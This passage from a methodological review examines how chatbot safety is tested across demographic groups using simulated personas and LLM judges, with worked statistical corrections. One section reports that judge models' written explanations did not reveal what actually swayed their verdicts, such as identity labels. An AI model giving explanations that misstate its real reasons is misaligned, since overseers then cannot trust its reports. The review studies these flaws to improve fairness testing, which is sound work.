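The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. Lutz and colleagues counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, and measured how much the texts for each group varied in meaning. Nonbinary personas generally had the most marked words and the least variety. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also had many marked words and little variety. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. In a safety test, a switch to Spanish could produce a gap between groups just because the chatbot handles Spanish less well.

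Interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes and smaller disparities between groups, and brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real group members. OLMo-2-7B did best, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters.

Names may reduce stereotyping partly because models don't infer the group from them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, failed to identify most Black users as Black when their prompts contained only a name. The better survey answers suggest there are other reasons too, but the survey comparison covered only eight groups and left out nonbinary and Middle Eastern personas.

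Lutz and colleagues also treat distinctive self-descriptions as a fault, since there is little evidence that race or gender alone sets real people's self-descriptions apart. This seems right for a bio, but a simulator meant to predict outcomes should reproduce whatever differences in writing the real groups have. The prompt with the fewest stereotypes could prevent that by making everyone write alike.

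### Simulated users beside real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones, which covered 16 kinds of task, from travel planning to mental health. The researchers summarized what each user wanted and had seven simulators pursue the same goal in conversation with GPT-4o mini. Six simulators were general-purpose models with a prompt. Three of these played "a human user", and the other three received a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real conversations to write user messages.

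The last column of the table shows how much each simulator differed from real users in the kinds of personal information it revealed, so lower values are better.

| User | Average words per conversation | Distance from real users in personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 23 |
| Gemma 3, no specific persona | 309 | 58 |
| Gemma 3, with persona | 412 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini, no specific persona | 418 | 50 |
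| GPT-4o mini, with persona | 524 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2, no specific persona | 659 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, with persona | 2,102 | 92 |

The prompted simulators wrote two to fourteen times as much as real users. They generally revealed more about themselves and gave the chatbot far more positive feedback, and most made fewer language errors. Liu, Yun and colleagues conclude that tests with these simulators may make chatbots look better than they are.

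Adding a persona made all three models less realistic on both measures in the table. This is a problem for demographic tests, which require personas. A model given a profile seems prone to reciting it, so the chatbot gets details that a real user might mention late or never.

UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, but the comparison gave it an advantage. Some of the real conversations came from the dataset its developers trained it on, and the researchers discarded any of its messages longer than 25 words.

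The study doesn't break its results down by demographic group. If a simulator is equally talkative for every group, much of the error may cancel out when groups are compared, but that uniformity can also hide a real disparity. Suppose older users leave out their medications more often than younger users and get worse advice as a result. A simulator that lists everyone's medications in the first message will make the advice look equally safe for both groups.

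Real people write more in some kinds of task than in others, but the prompted simulators hardly reproduced this pattern. Across the 16 kinds of task, the correlation between real and simulated word counts was between −0.02 and 0.26. This is indirect evidence that simulators may also miss how writing differs between groups of users, although a persona prompt at least names the group.

### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

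To check a simulated group difference, testers need answers from real members of the groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's *Plausible but Not Valid* has such answers for a questionnaire, but not for conversations. In 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 statements about their work engagement, performance and attitudes toward change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and asked each model to answer as each employee. They then changed one field of each profile and asked again.

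The table gives average sizes in standard deviations of the human scores, so that 0.5 means half the typical spread between people.

| Field changed | Shift in the models' answers | Difference between the human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education (university or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | None detected |

For role and education, the models' answers almost always shifted in the same direction as the human difference. The agreement in size is weaker evidence than it appears. The swap changes only the role, while real managers may also differ from other employees in age, education and tenure, so the table compares the effect of one field with the whole difference between two groups of people. The human figure for education also comes from only 15 people with secondary education, so few that chance alone would produce an average difference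 of about 0.2 even if education had no effect.

The human data don't support the models' gender shift, and its direction agreed with the human estimates only half the time. But the sample could reliably detect only fairly large differences, typically 0.45 or more, so it can't rule out a real difference of 0.06.

A good match on one questionnaire also does not carry over to another. In the abortion-stigma study, very religious women judged themselves more harshly than somewhat religious women did, by 0.26 points on the scale. All five models reproduced the direction of this difference, but OSS-20B produced a gap of 0.79 points.

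The simulated employees' answers also varied less than those of real employees. A typical real employee's answers across the questionnaire had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for the models. On each question, the simulated employees differed from one another about half as much as real employees did.

This shrinkage can inflate a subgroup gap. Researchers often express a gap as a standardized effect, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation:

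$$
d = \frac{\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B}{\sigma}
$$

If two groups differ by 0.1 points and people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standardized difference is $d = 0.1$. If the simulator halves the standard deviation, the same 0.1 points give $d = 0.2$, and a test needs a quarter as many personas to find the gap statistically significant. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend reporting shifts in human standard deviations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gender effect of 0.10 in human standard deviations, but 0.40 by a common measure that divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between personas.

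The researchers also scored each model's overall similarity to the human data, from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81, a Gaussian copula scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The copula is a statistical formula that contains no language model. It used the other 163 employees' answers to estimate how often each answer occurs and which answers go together, then generated new respondents without using any profiles. A simulator can therefore reach a high similarity score without any information about the people it imitates.

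Group differences make up only a tenth of that score. On that part alone, the top-ranked model scored 0.52 and the copula 0.38, so the profiles did help the model. The real answers scored 0.67. A copula that also received the profiles reached 0.77, though it had learned from more employees' data.

Using several simulators may not solve the problem. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all the models' answers, similarity fell to 0.56, lower than for any individual model. Averaging removed much of the variation between people but kept the models' shared errors.

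### When the simulator refuses the role

For some personas, the language model simulating the user refuses to play the part, which leaves no conversation to score. These refusals are missing data, whereas a refusal by the chatbot under test is a result.

In the abortion-stigma study, Sharma and colleagues ran each persona three times. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 60% of personas aged 15 to 18 but only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. It also refused at least once for 61.2% of personas who had not finished high school, compared with 4.2% of those with some college education. Some refusals mentioned that the persona was a minor, while others objected to the topic of abortion.

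These percentages overstate how much data the study lost. The model refused about 9% of the personas in any one run, but it refused only 17 of the 627 in all three. Sharma and colleagues dropped those 17 and, for each of the others, averaged the runs without a refusal. A test that ran each persona only once would have lost about 9% of them.

What dropping refusals does to an average depends on how many there are and on which conversations they remove. Let $r$ be the share of conversations that the simulator refuses, $\mu_A$ the average score of those it completes, and $\mu_R$ the average that the refused ones would have received. The true average is

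$$
\mu = (1 - r)\,\mu_A + r\,\mu_R
$$

A team that drops refusals reports $\mu_A$ instead, which is off by $r(\mu_A - \mu_R)$. The error is zero if the refused conversations resemble the others. They often won't, because simulators are likely to refuse the most sensitive ones, where the chatbot's advice may also be worst.

Suppose the insurer compares teenagers with young adults, and its simulator refuses 60% of the teenagers' conversations and 6.6% of the young adults'. Completed conversations score 5.5 on average in both groups, and the refused ones would have averaged 4.5.

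| | Teenagers | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average after dropping refusals | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| True average | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Lowest and highest possible average | 2.8 to 6.4 | 5.2 to 5.6 |

The team reports no gap, but the true gap is about half a point. With other numbers, dropping refusals could also create an apparent gap between groups that the chatbot serves equally well.

The team can't know the true averages, but it can calculate the ranges in the last row by giving every refused conversation the lowest possible score, 1, and then the highest, 7. The range for teenagers is so wide that the team can't tell from the data which group gets safer advice.

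A different simulator may avoid the problem, since none of the other five models that Sharma and colleagues tried refused. The team should rerun every persona with the new simulator. If the team replaced only the refused conversations, most teenagers would have a different simulator from most young adults, and any difference between the two simulators would look like a difference between the age groups.

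Conversations can also drop out of a comparison because of what the chatbot does. SAFE-Teen can compare accepting outside help with declining it only in conversations where the chatbot offered it. The 17.6-point effect therefore describes only those conversations, and chatbots that seldom suggest outside help contribute little to it.

### What clinicians' ratings cover

Clinicians rated how realistic the simulated users seemed in both mental-health tests. In an early check of VERA-MH, 15 clinicians gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*). For SAFE-Teen, four clinicians compared two candidate simulators on ten conversations without knowing which model had written which. They called GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in seven of its 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest. Mock and colleagues chose Terra because the other candidate,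 GPT-5.4 mini, did slightly worse, but no adolescents checked the messages.

Ratings like these help to catch obvious faults and to choose between simulators, but how well they measure resemblance to real users is less clear. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, and that people are usually much more direct with chatbots than with therapists. A simulated user could therefore sound right to a clinician because it talks like a therapy patient, even if real chatbot users talk differently.

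Realism ratings are even weaker evidence about group comparisons, because clinicians judge one conversation at a time. Suppose half of real users in each of two groups mention their distress early, but a simulator has 80% of one group and 20% of the other do so. Clinicians could still give every conversation a 5, because early and late disclosure are both believable and no single transcript shows that the proportions are wrong.

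Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, made a more useful check for this purpose. They compared the traits that the VERA-MH prompts had requested with those that clinicians saw in the conversations. The level of suicide risk usually came through as intended. The level of disclosure matched exactly in only a minority of conversations, although most mismatches were by a single category. (The developers have since changed the simulation process.)

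If a simulator makes every persona one category too open, much of the error may cancel when groups are compared, but if it does this only for younger personas, it creates the late-disclosure artifact for older ones. Breaking down the mismatches by group would show which is happening. This breakdown isn't possible for race in VERA-MH, because Belli and colleagues left race out of the profiles and withheld the personas' names from the simulator to avoid stereotypes. This removes one source of artifacts, but it also prevents the test from detecting whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently.

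Some developers instead check whether simulated users behave consistently with their profiles. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had simulated users try out applications such as a beauty-product recommender and then rate them. Human judges found the users' behavior highly consistent with their personas, but a caricature of a nail technician would also fit a nail technician's profile. The simulator produced the ratings as well as the conversations, so when simulated nail professionals rated the recommender lower than simulated ordinary customers did, the difference partly reflected how the model portrays nail professionals' preferences. *PersonaEval* leaves the comparison with real users to future work.

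## Judges that score groups differently

A judge's mistakes can produce a subgroup gap when they affect one group more than another. The arithmetic is simplest when the judge labels each reply safe or unsafe.

### How errors create a gap and how they shrink one

Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of safe replies that it labels unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe replies is $\theta$, the judge reports a rate of

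$$
p = s\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)
$$

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives unsafe replies to 10% of White personas and 10% of Black ones. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies to White personas and 8% of those to Black personas. It then reports

$$
\text{White: } 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 10.8\% \qquad \text{Black: } 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.08 \times 0.90 = 16.2\%
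$$

The judge has produced a false gap of 5.4 points between groups that the chatbot serves equally well. False positives distort the comparison most when unsafe replies are rare, because most replies are then safe ones that the judge can wrongly flag. If the judge's sensitivity had instead differed by 6 points between the groups, the false gap would have been only 0.6 points.

A team that knows the judge's error rates for each group can solve the equation for the true rate:

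$$
\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f} \qquad \text{White: } \frac{0.108 - 0.02}{0.9 - 0.02} = 10\% \qquad \text{Black: } \frac{0.162 - 0.08}{0.9 - 0.08} = 10\%
$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

Even a judge with the same error rates for both groups shrinks real gaps. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 15%, and the judge has a sensitivity $s$ of 0.8 and a false-positive rate $f$ of 5% for both groups. It reports 8.75% and 16.25%. Both figures are too high, but the gap between them has fallen from 10 points to 7.5. With equal error rates, the reported gap is always the true gap multiplied by $s - f$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to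 the truth.

### How group reaches the judge

A judge's errors can differ between groups because persona details, dialect or style affect its scores, or because its scores reflect one group's view of what is offensive.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges react to stated identities. The researchers showed six models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and asked which response in each pair was better. A line added after each response described its supposed author, for example as Black or White. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. A model unaffected by the labels would choose the same response both times.

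Education labels had the largest effects. Qwen3-235B chose the first story 74 points more often when its author was labeled educated and the other author uneducated than when the labels were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku favored stories by "old" authors by 29 points. Gender labels shifted choices by at most 6 points in either direction. Ethnicity labels also had small and inconsistent effects, and the largest reported shift was 8 points in favor of stories by "Black" authors.

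These are net figures, so a judge that changed ten verdicts in each direction would score zero. The labels also described the author of a response, whereas the insurer's judge would see a label for the user. The experiment is good evidence that identity labels can change a verdict, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how much labels would affect its own judge.

The judges' explanations did not reliably show what influenced their choices. None of the six models' explanations for choosing between stories mentioned age. Qwen's explanations for factual answers mentioned ethnicity 46% of the time, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

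Writing style can affect scores even without a group label. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, trying to keep the content unchanged. Two models graded every version from 1 to 10 and were explicitly told not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many points essays lost on average.

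| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Most penalties in mathematics and programming were close to zero, and only one of the 12 comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant. The penalty for informal essays varied little from essay to essay. Llama's deductions had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so most essays lost close to two points.

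An essay's content is harder to keep fixed than an equation's. A casual rewrite may weaken an argument, and the study has no human grades to show whether the rewritten essays deserved the same mark. Also, the insurer's judge scores the chatbot's writing, not the user's. A user's style can lower the score if it affects how the judge reads the reply, or if the chatbot adopts the user's casual tone and the judge penalizes it. The contrast between subjects suggests that a judge asked whether a dose is correct would be less affected by style than one asked whether the advice is "appropriately careful".

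### Whose view of offensiveness the judge shares

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) compared nine models with White, Black and Asian Americans who had rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, both from 1 to 5. On average, Black participants rated the comments 2.10 for offensiveness, Asian participants 1.91 and White participants 1.87.

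The models predicted ratings for the same texts without being told about any group, and the researchers measured how far each prediction was from each group's average. For politeness, all nine models had larger typical errors for Black participants (by 0.07 to 0.27 points) and Asian participants (by 0.11 to 0.21 points) than for White participants. For offensiveness, six models were significantly further from Black participants' average ratings than from White participants', two showed no clear difference, and one was slightly closer to Black participants'.

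Part of this difference may be an artifact of sample size. Far fewer Black and Asian participants rated each text, so their averages are noisier, and even an unbiased model would appear further from them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* checked for this with 23 newer models, partly on the same ratings. When the researchers matched the number of raters per group, the gaps shrank, but instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are) still came closest to White raters.

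This kind of bias can hide a real gap. Suppose 10% of the replies to White personas and 15% of those to Black personas would offend the people they are meant for. The judge flags 5% of the inoffensive replies in both groups. It catches 90% of the replies that would offend White users but only 60% of those that would offend Black users. In total, it flags 13.5% of the replies to White personas and 13.25% of those to Black personas, so the 5-point gap doesn't show up in the results.

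### Judge severity and differential judge functioning

In educational testing, severity is a rater's tendency to give low scores on a scale. Differential judge functioning occurs when a judge's severity depends on the group or kind of material it is scoring.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant shift in scores doesn't change the correlation, so a judge could correlate equally well with human scores in two groups while marking one group much lower.

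Sunkavalli then compared each judge's severity on the Portuguese and English essays, measured in standard deviations of the human scores. Severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 between the two sets, depending on the judge, and the analysis flagged 5 of the 11 judges for differential functioning. This comparison is between two corpora rather than demographic groups, and neither corpus records the students' demographics.

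The result is hard to interpret even as a comparison of corpora, because the essays differed in language, genre, scoring rubric and student population. Sunkavalli labels the analysis exploratory. The rubric alone may explain much of the result. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41. Still, the audit gives the insurer a reason to check its judge on replies to Black personas too, rather than assume that results for White personas also hold for them.

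A judge's severity can also depend on quality. On two of the four English essay sets, every judge was more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Leniency toward weak replies makes a real gap between a group that gets good replies and one that gets poor replies look smaller, much as equal error rates do.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model that separates severity from compression. If a reply has true quality $q$, the chance that the judge gives it a score of at least $k$ is

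$$
P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(q - b_k)}}
$$

The thresholds $b_k$ are the levels of quality at which the judge moves up to the next score, so a severe judge has high thresholds. A low value of $a$ means the judge hardly distinguishes good replies from bad ones. Choi and colleagues used the model to test whether judges stay consistent when a prompt contains typos or synonyms. Testers could also fit separate thresholds for each persona group, but if the judge were harsher or more lenient toward one group by the same amount on every item, this would look like a difference in quality.

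Updating the judge model can also change its severity. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points, or 0.74 human standard deviations. A team that scored its White personas before such an update and its Black personas afterwards would find a large gap that had nothing to do with race. Scoring both groups with the same version, in random order, prevents this. Averaging repeated scores would not remove the gap, because it makes the scores more stable without correcting their bias.

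### Hiding the persona or swapping it

The easiest remedy is to hide the persona from the judge. The insurer's team can delete the memory line and any names from the transcripts before scoring. This stops the judge from reacting to a label, but dialect remains in the user's messages, and the chatbot's reply may mention the user's group.

Hiding the whole profile can also make the scores less accurate. The judge that Kempermann and colleagues used detected the risk to highly vulnerable users only when it was given their profiles. The insurer's team could therefore remove race and keep illnesses and medications. But sometimes the judge needs information about the group itself, such as the user's skin color in the question about an infected rash.

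A swap test measures how a judge reacts to demographic identifiers but doesn't prevent that reaction. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends giving the judge equivalent clinical cases that have different identifiers. The review describes demographic bias in a judge as very harmful and hard to detect.

The insurer's team could take saved transcripts from both groups and have the judge score each one twice, changing only the name from a White one to a Black one. Any consistent difference in scores would then be due to the name. If the judge scores the same replies 0.05 points lower under Black names, this effect accounts for 0.05 of the 0.4-point gap. The team should look separately at items like the rash question, where different scores would be justified.

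Swapping names tests only the effect of names. To test the effect of dialect, the team would have to rewrite the user's messages, check that they still mean the same thing, and leave the chatbot's replies unchanged. A judge whose standard for offensiveness matches that of White raters could pass both tests, because it would apply the same standard to both versions of a transcript, so the team would need human raters to find that problem.

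### Human labels within each group

To correct the judge's scores, the team can have people label a random sample of replies from each group, then compare these labels with the judge's to estimate $s$ and $f$ for each group.

Pooling the groups to reduce labeling can widen a false gap between them. In the first example, the false-positive rates were 2% and 8%, so a pooled sample with equal numbers from each group would give 5%. Correcting with that figure turns the reported rates of 10.8% and 16.2% into 6.8% and 13.2%, which increases the false gap from 5.4 points to 6.4.

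Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between AI models. The correction divides by $J$, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, especially when the judge is poor. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. A second judge had values of 0.18 and 0.53. Using a shared correction on these questions produced a confident estimate that favored the wrong model. Fiedler did not compare demographic groups, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

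Correcting each group separately takes many labels. Suppose the team labels 200 replies per group, and the judge scores many more, enough that chance hardly affects its reported rates. With the error rates from the first example, the approximate 95% margins of error for the gap are as follows.

| Method | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 points |
| Correction with $s$ and $f$ | ±5.3 points |
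| PPI++ | ±3.8 points |

The correction does little better than ignoring the judge altogether. It uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates and disregards how many unsafe replies the people found. PPI++, a method that Fiedler also tested, uses both:

$$
\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labeled}})
$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of labeled replies that people called unsafe, and the terms in brackets are the shares that the judge called unsafe among all replies and among the labeled ones. Suppose people find 8% of the labeled replies to Black personas unsafe, and the judge flags 13% of that sample but 16.2% of all replies. The sample probably contained a smaller share of unsafe replies than the full set, so the method raises the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels. With $\lambda$ at 0.54,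 about the best value here, the estimate becomes 9.7%.

Lee and colleagues show that the older correction remains valid even if the labeled replies contain a different mix of safe and unsafe replies from the test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI++ can go wrong in that case, but it is usually the better choice when the labeled replies are a random sample from the test itself. Halving any of the margins takes about four times as many labels.

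*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates judges group by group, but warns that this method may not protect groups missing from the human data and that it inherits any flaws in the human labels.

### Persona raters and the doubly robust method

Hiring human raters from each group is expensive, so some testers ask a model to play them. These persona raters tend to exaggerate group differences. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Black raters scored comments as more offensive than the average rater did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling instruction-tuned judges to answer as a Black rater raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, but giving the judges a female profile raised their scores by 0.039.

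Refusals can also make persona raters look better than they are. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings came closer to those of Black participants when the prompt asked how a Black person would rate the text. But GPT-3.5 gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments with that prompt, versus about 1% when the prompt named no group. The improvement therefore applies only to the 29% of comments with valid ratings.

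Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use persona ratings as a clue to what people would say, not as a replacement for people. Their method is for cases where the available human raters differ from the population of interest, or where some raters drop out. It estimates the average rating that the target population would give:

$$
\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat\alpha_j\,(y_j - \hat\mu_j)
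$$

The first term is the average of a statistical model's predicted human ratings, $\hat\mu$, over $N_t$ combinations of rater and text from the target population. The model bases each prediction on the rater's characteristics, the text and the persona rating. The second term corrects for the model's errors, using the actual human ratings, $y_j$, among the $N_s$ combinations in the available sample. The weight $\hat\alpha_j$ is larger for raters and texts that the sample underrepresents, and zero where a rater gave no rating.

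Suppose the insurer wants to know how safe its Black customers would consider the chatbot's replies. Half of these customers are over 50, but only 20% of the insurer's Black raters are. The model predicts an average rating of 5.6. Its predictions are 0.1 too high for the younger raters and 0.7 too high for the older ones. An unweighted correction would subtract 0.22. The weighted correction counts both age groups equally, because each makes up half of the customers, and subtracts 0.4, which gives 5.2.

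A "doubly robust" estimate can be sound if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES, with deliberately unrepresentative raters and texts. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
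| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI (a refinement of PPI++) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ did badly because it assumes the labeled sample is random, and in the experiments it wasn't. A team that can randomly sample both replies and raters has less need for the more complicated method.

The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5, so only DICES tests the method against human judgment. On DICES, the intervals missed the true average 14% of the time instead of 5%. The persona ratings in the main DICES experiments were actual human ratings with added error. The doubly robust method also did better than RePPI in additional runs with ratings from real models, even though those ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.23 to 0.43. A team could apply the same approach to each group, but the experiments only estimated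 a population's average rating, so they don't show how well the method measures a gap between groups.

The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text the same way, whether they belong to the sample or the target population. For the insurer, a 60-year-old Black rater recruited online would have to judge a reply as a 60-year-old Black customer would. That may be false if the customers are ill or if the online raters have used chatbots far more, and better persona ratings wouldn't fix the problem.

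### Whose labels count as truth

Correcting a judge requires a true label for each reply. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. This assumption is reasonable for the maximum dose of a painkiller, where clinicians can look at the evidence and a rater's race shouldn't matter, but much less reasonable for whether a reply is condescending.

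Suppose White and Black raters both label all of the chatbot's replies, and the table shows the share that each group finds offensive.

| | Replies to White personas | Replies to Black personas |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 10% | 10% |
| Black raters | 12% | 18% |

The chatbot treats both groups equally by White raters' standards, but by Black raters' standards it offends Black personas 6 percentage points more often, perhaps through remarks that White raters don't notice. A mostly White panel that settled disagreements by majority vote would report little or no gap. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, White participants' average offensiveness rating was within 0.02 points of the overall average, while Black participants' average was more than 0.2 points higher.

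Some teams might instead have each group rate the replies to its own personas. That would give 10% and 18%, a gap of 8 points, but 2 of those points reflect the Black raters' stricter standard, which also shows in their ratings of the replies to White personas. The 8-point gap is the right figure for the claim that Black users more often receive replies that they themselves find offensive. To test whether the chatbot writes differently to Black users, a team has to apply the same standard to both sets of replies, which gives a gap of 0 or 6 points, depending on whose standard it uses. Reporting all four percentages shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

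People within a group disagree too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* describes a Reddit comment that criticizes men for making laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and both groups had the same average, between the second and third points of a five-point scale. Each man chose the second or third point. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the third point, and one found it very offensive. A judge calibrated to the women's average would have agreed with at most one of the four women.

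## Differential item functioning: comparing groups item by item

The insurer's gap of 0.4 is an average over 200 items. The chatbot might give Black personas slightly less safe advice about everything, or much less safe advice about only a few topics. An average can also stay the same while scores on individual items change. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that giving a model a demographic persona could redistribute its errors among groups even when its overall agreement with real survey answers looked stable. Those personas were survey respondents rather than users, but the same can happen with a safety score.

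Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) identify the items on which groups differ. They compare the groups on one item at a time, among test-takers with similar overall results.

### Runs as test-takers

In a school's data table, each row is a pupil and each column is a question. In a persona test, each row is a run, in which one model with one persona responds to all the items. Each run belongs to its persona's group, and the matching variable is the run's overall safety score, such as the share of items answered safely.

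The insurer's original test produced only two averages, so the team needs many more runs. Suppose it is choosing among several chatbots and collects 150 runs with White personas and 120 with Black personas. Each chatbot's share of the runs is the same in both groups. The team counts a judge's score of 6 or 7 as safe and anything lower as unsafe.

The formulas apply unchanged. Wallin and Huang (2026), in a review also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, list "an experimentally defined condition" as a possible grouping variable, alongside gender, race and language. The closest published applications to AI compare other kinds of groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, had 102 models answer the same mathematics questions in 11 languages. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared OpenAI's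 models with Anthropic's on a safety benchmark.

A pupil belongs to a group before taking the test, whereas a persona is part of the prompt. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a dissertation that treats prompt formats as groups, warns that a prompt can change both how difficult a task is and how capable the model is. Across five models and 6,005 prompt formats, scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks became harder or easier relative to the others. A name in the chatbot's memory could likewise lower its safety overall, on a few specific items, or both.

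### What matching adds to an experiment

School testers match pupils on ability because the groups may differ in ability. The insurer's team doesn't need matching to learn that Black personas received fewer safe answers. It assigned the names itself and used the same items and the same mix of chatbots for both groups, so the raw gap on an item already estimates the total effect of the name on that item.

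The overall safety score depends partly on the name, so matching on it removes the part of the gap that the item shares with the rest of the test and leaves the part specific to the item. An item with no DIF can therefore have a large gap, if the gap is about what the run's overall safety would predict.

In school testing, a general difference between groups is often impact, meaning a real difference in the skill being tested, and testers look for unfairness in the items that depart from it. In a persona test, a general difference may be the unequal treatment the insurer is looking for, or it may be an artifact, such as a judge marking down every reply to a Black persona. A gap confined to a few items may likewise come from the chatbot's advice on one topic or from the wording of the questions. DIF tests separate general gaps from item-specific ones, but the team still has to find out which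 are real.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

The oldest common method sorts runs into bands by overall score and compares the groups within each band. The table shows safe answers to two of the insurer's items. White personas happen to have the same results on both.

| Overall safety of the run | White personas, items 1 and 2 | Black personas, item 1 | Black personas, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
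| Low | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Middle | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| High | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All runs | 96 of 150 (64%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

On item 1, the rate of safe answers was 14 points lower for Black personas than for White personas, but the two groups had equal rates within every band. The gap arises entirely because half of the Black personas' runs are in the low band, compared with about a quarter of the White personas' runs. On item 2, Black personas did worse both overall and within every band.

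The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. For band $k$, let $S_{Wk}$ and $U_{Wk}$ be the numbers of safe and unsafe answers to White personas, $S_{Bk}$ and $U_{Bk}$ the same for Black personas, and $n_k$ the total. Then

$$
\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k S_{Wk}\,U_{Bk}/n_k}{\sum_k U_{Wk}\,S_{Bk}/n_k}
$$

A value of 1 means that runs with similar overall safety have the same odds of a safe answer in both groups, as on item 1. For item 2,

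$$
\hat\alpha = \frac{12 \times 51/100 + 30 \times 24/90 + 54 \times 5/80}{28 \times 9/100 + 20 \times 16/90 + 6 \times 15/80} = \frac{17.50}{7.20} \approx 2.43
$$

so the odds of a safe answer are about 2.4 times as high for a White persona as for a Black persona in a comparable run.

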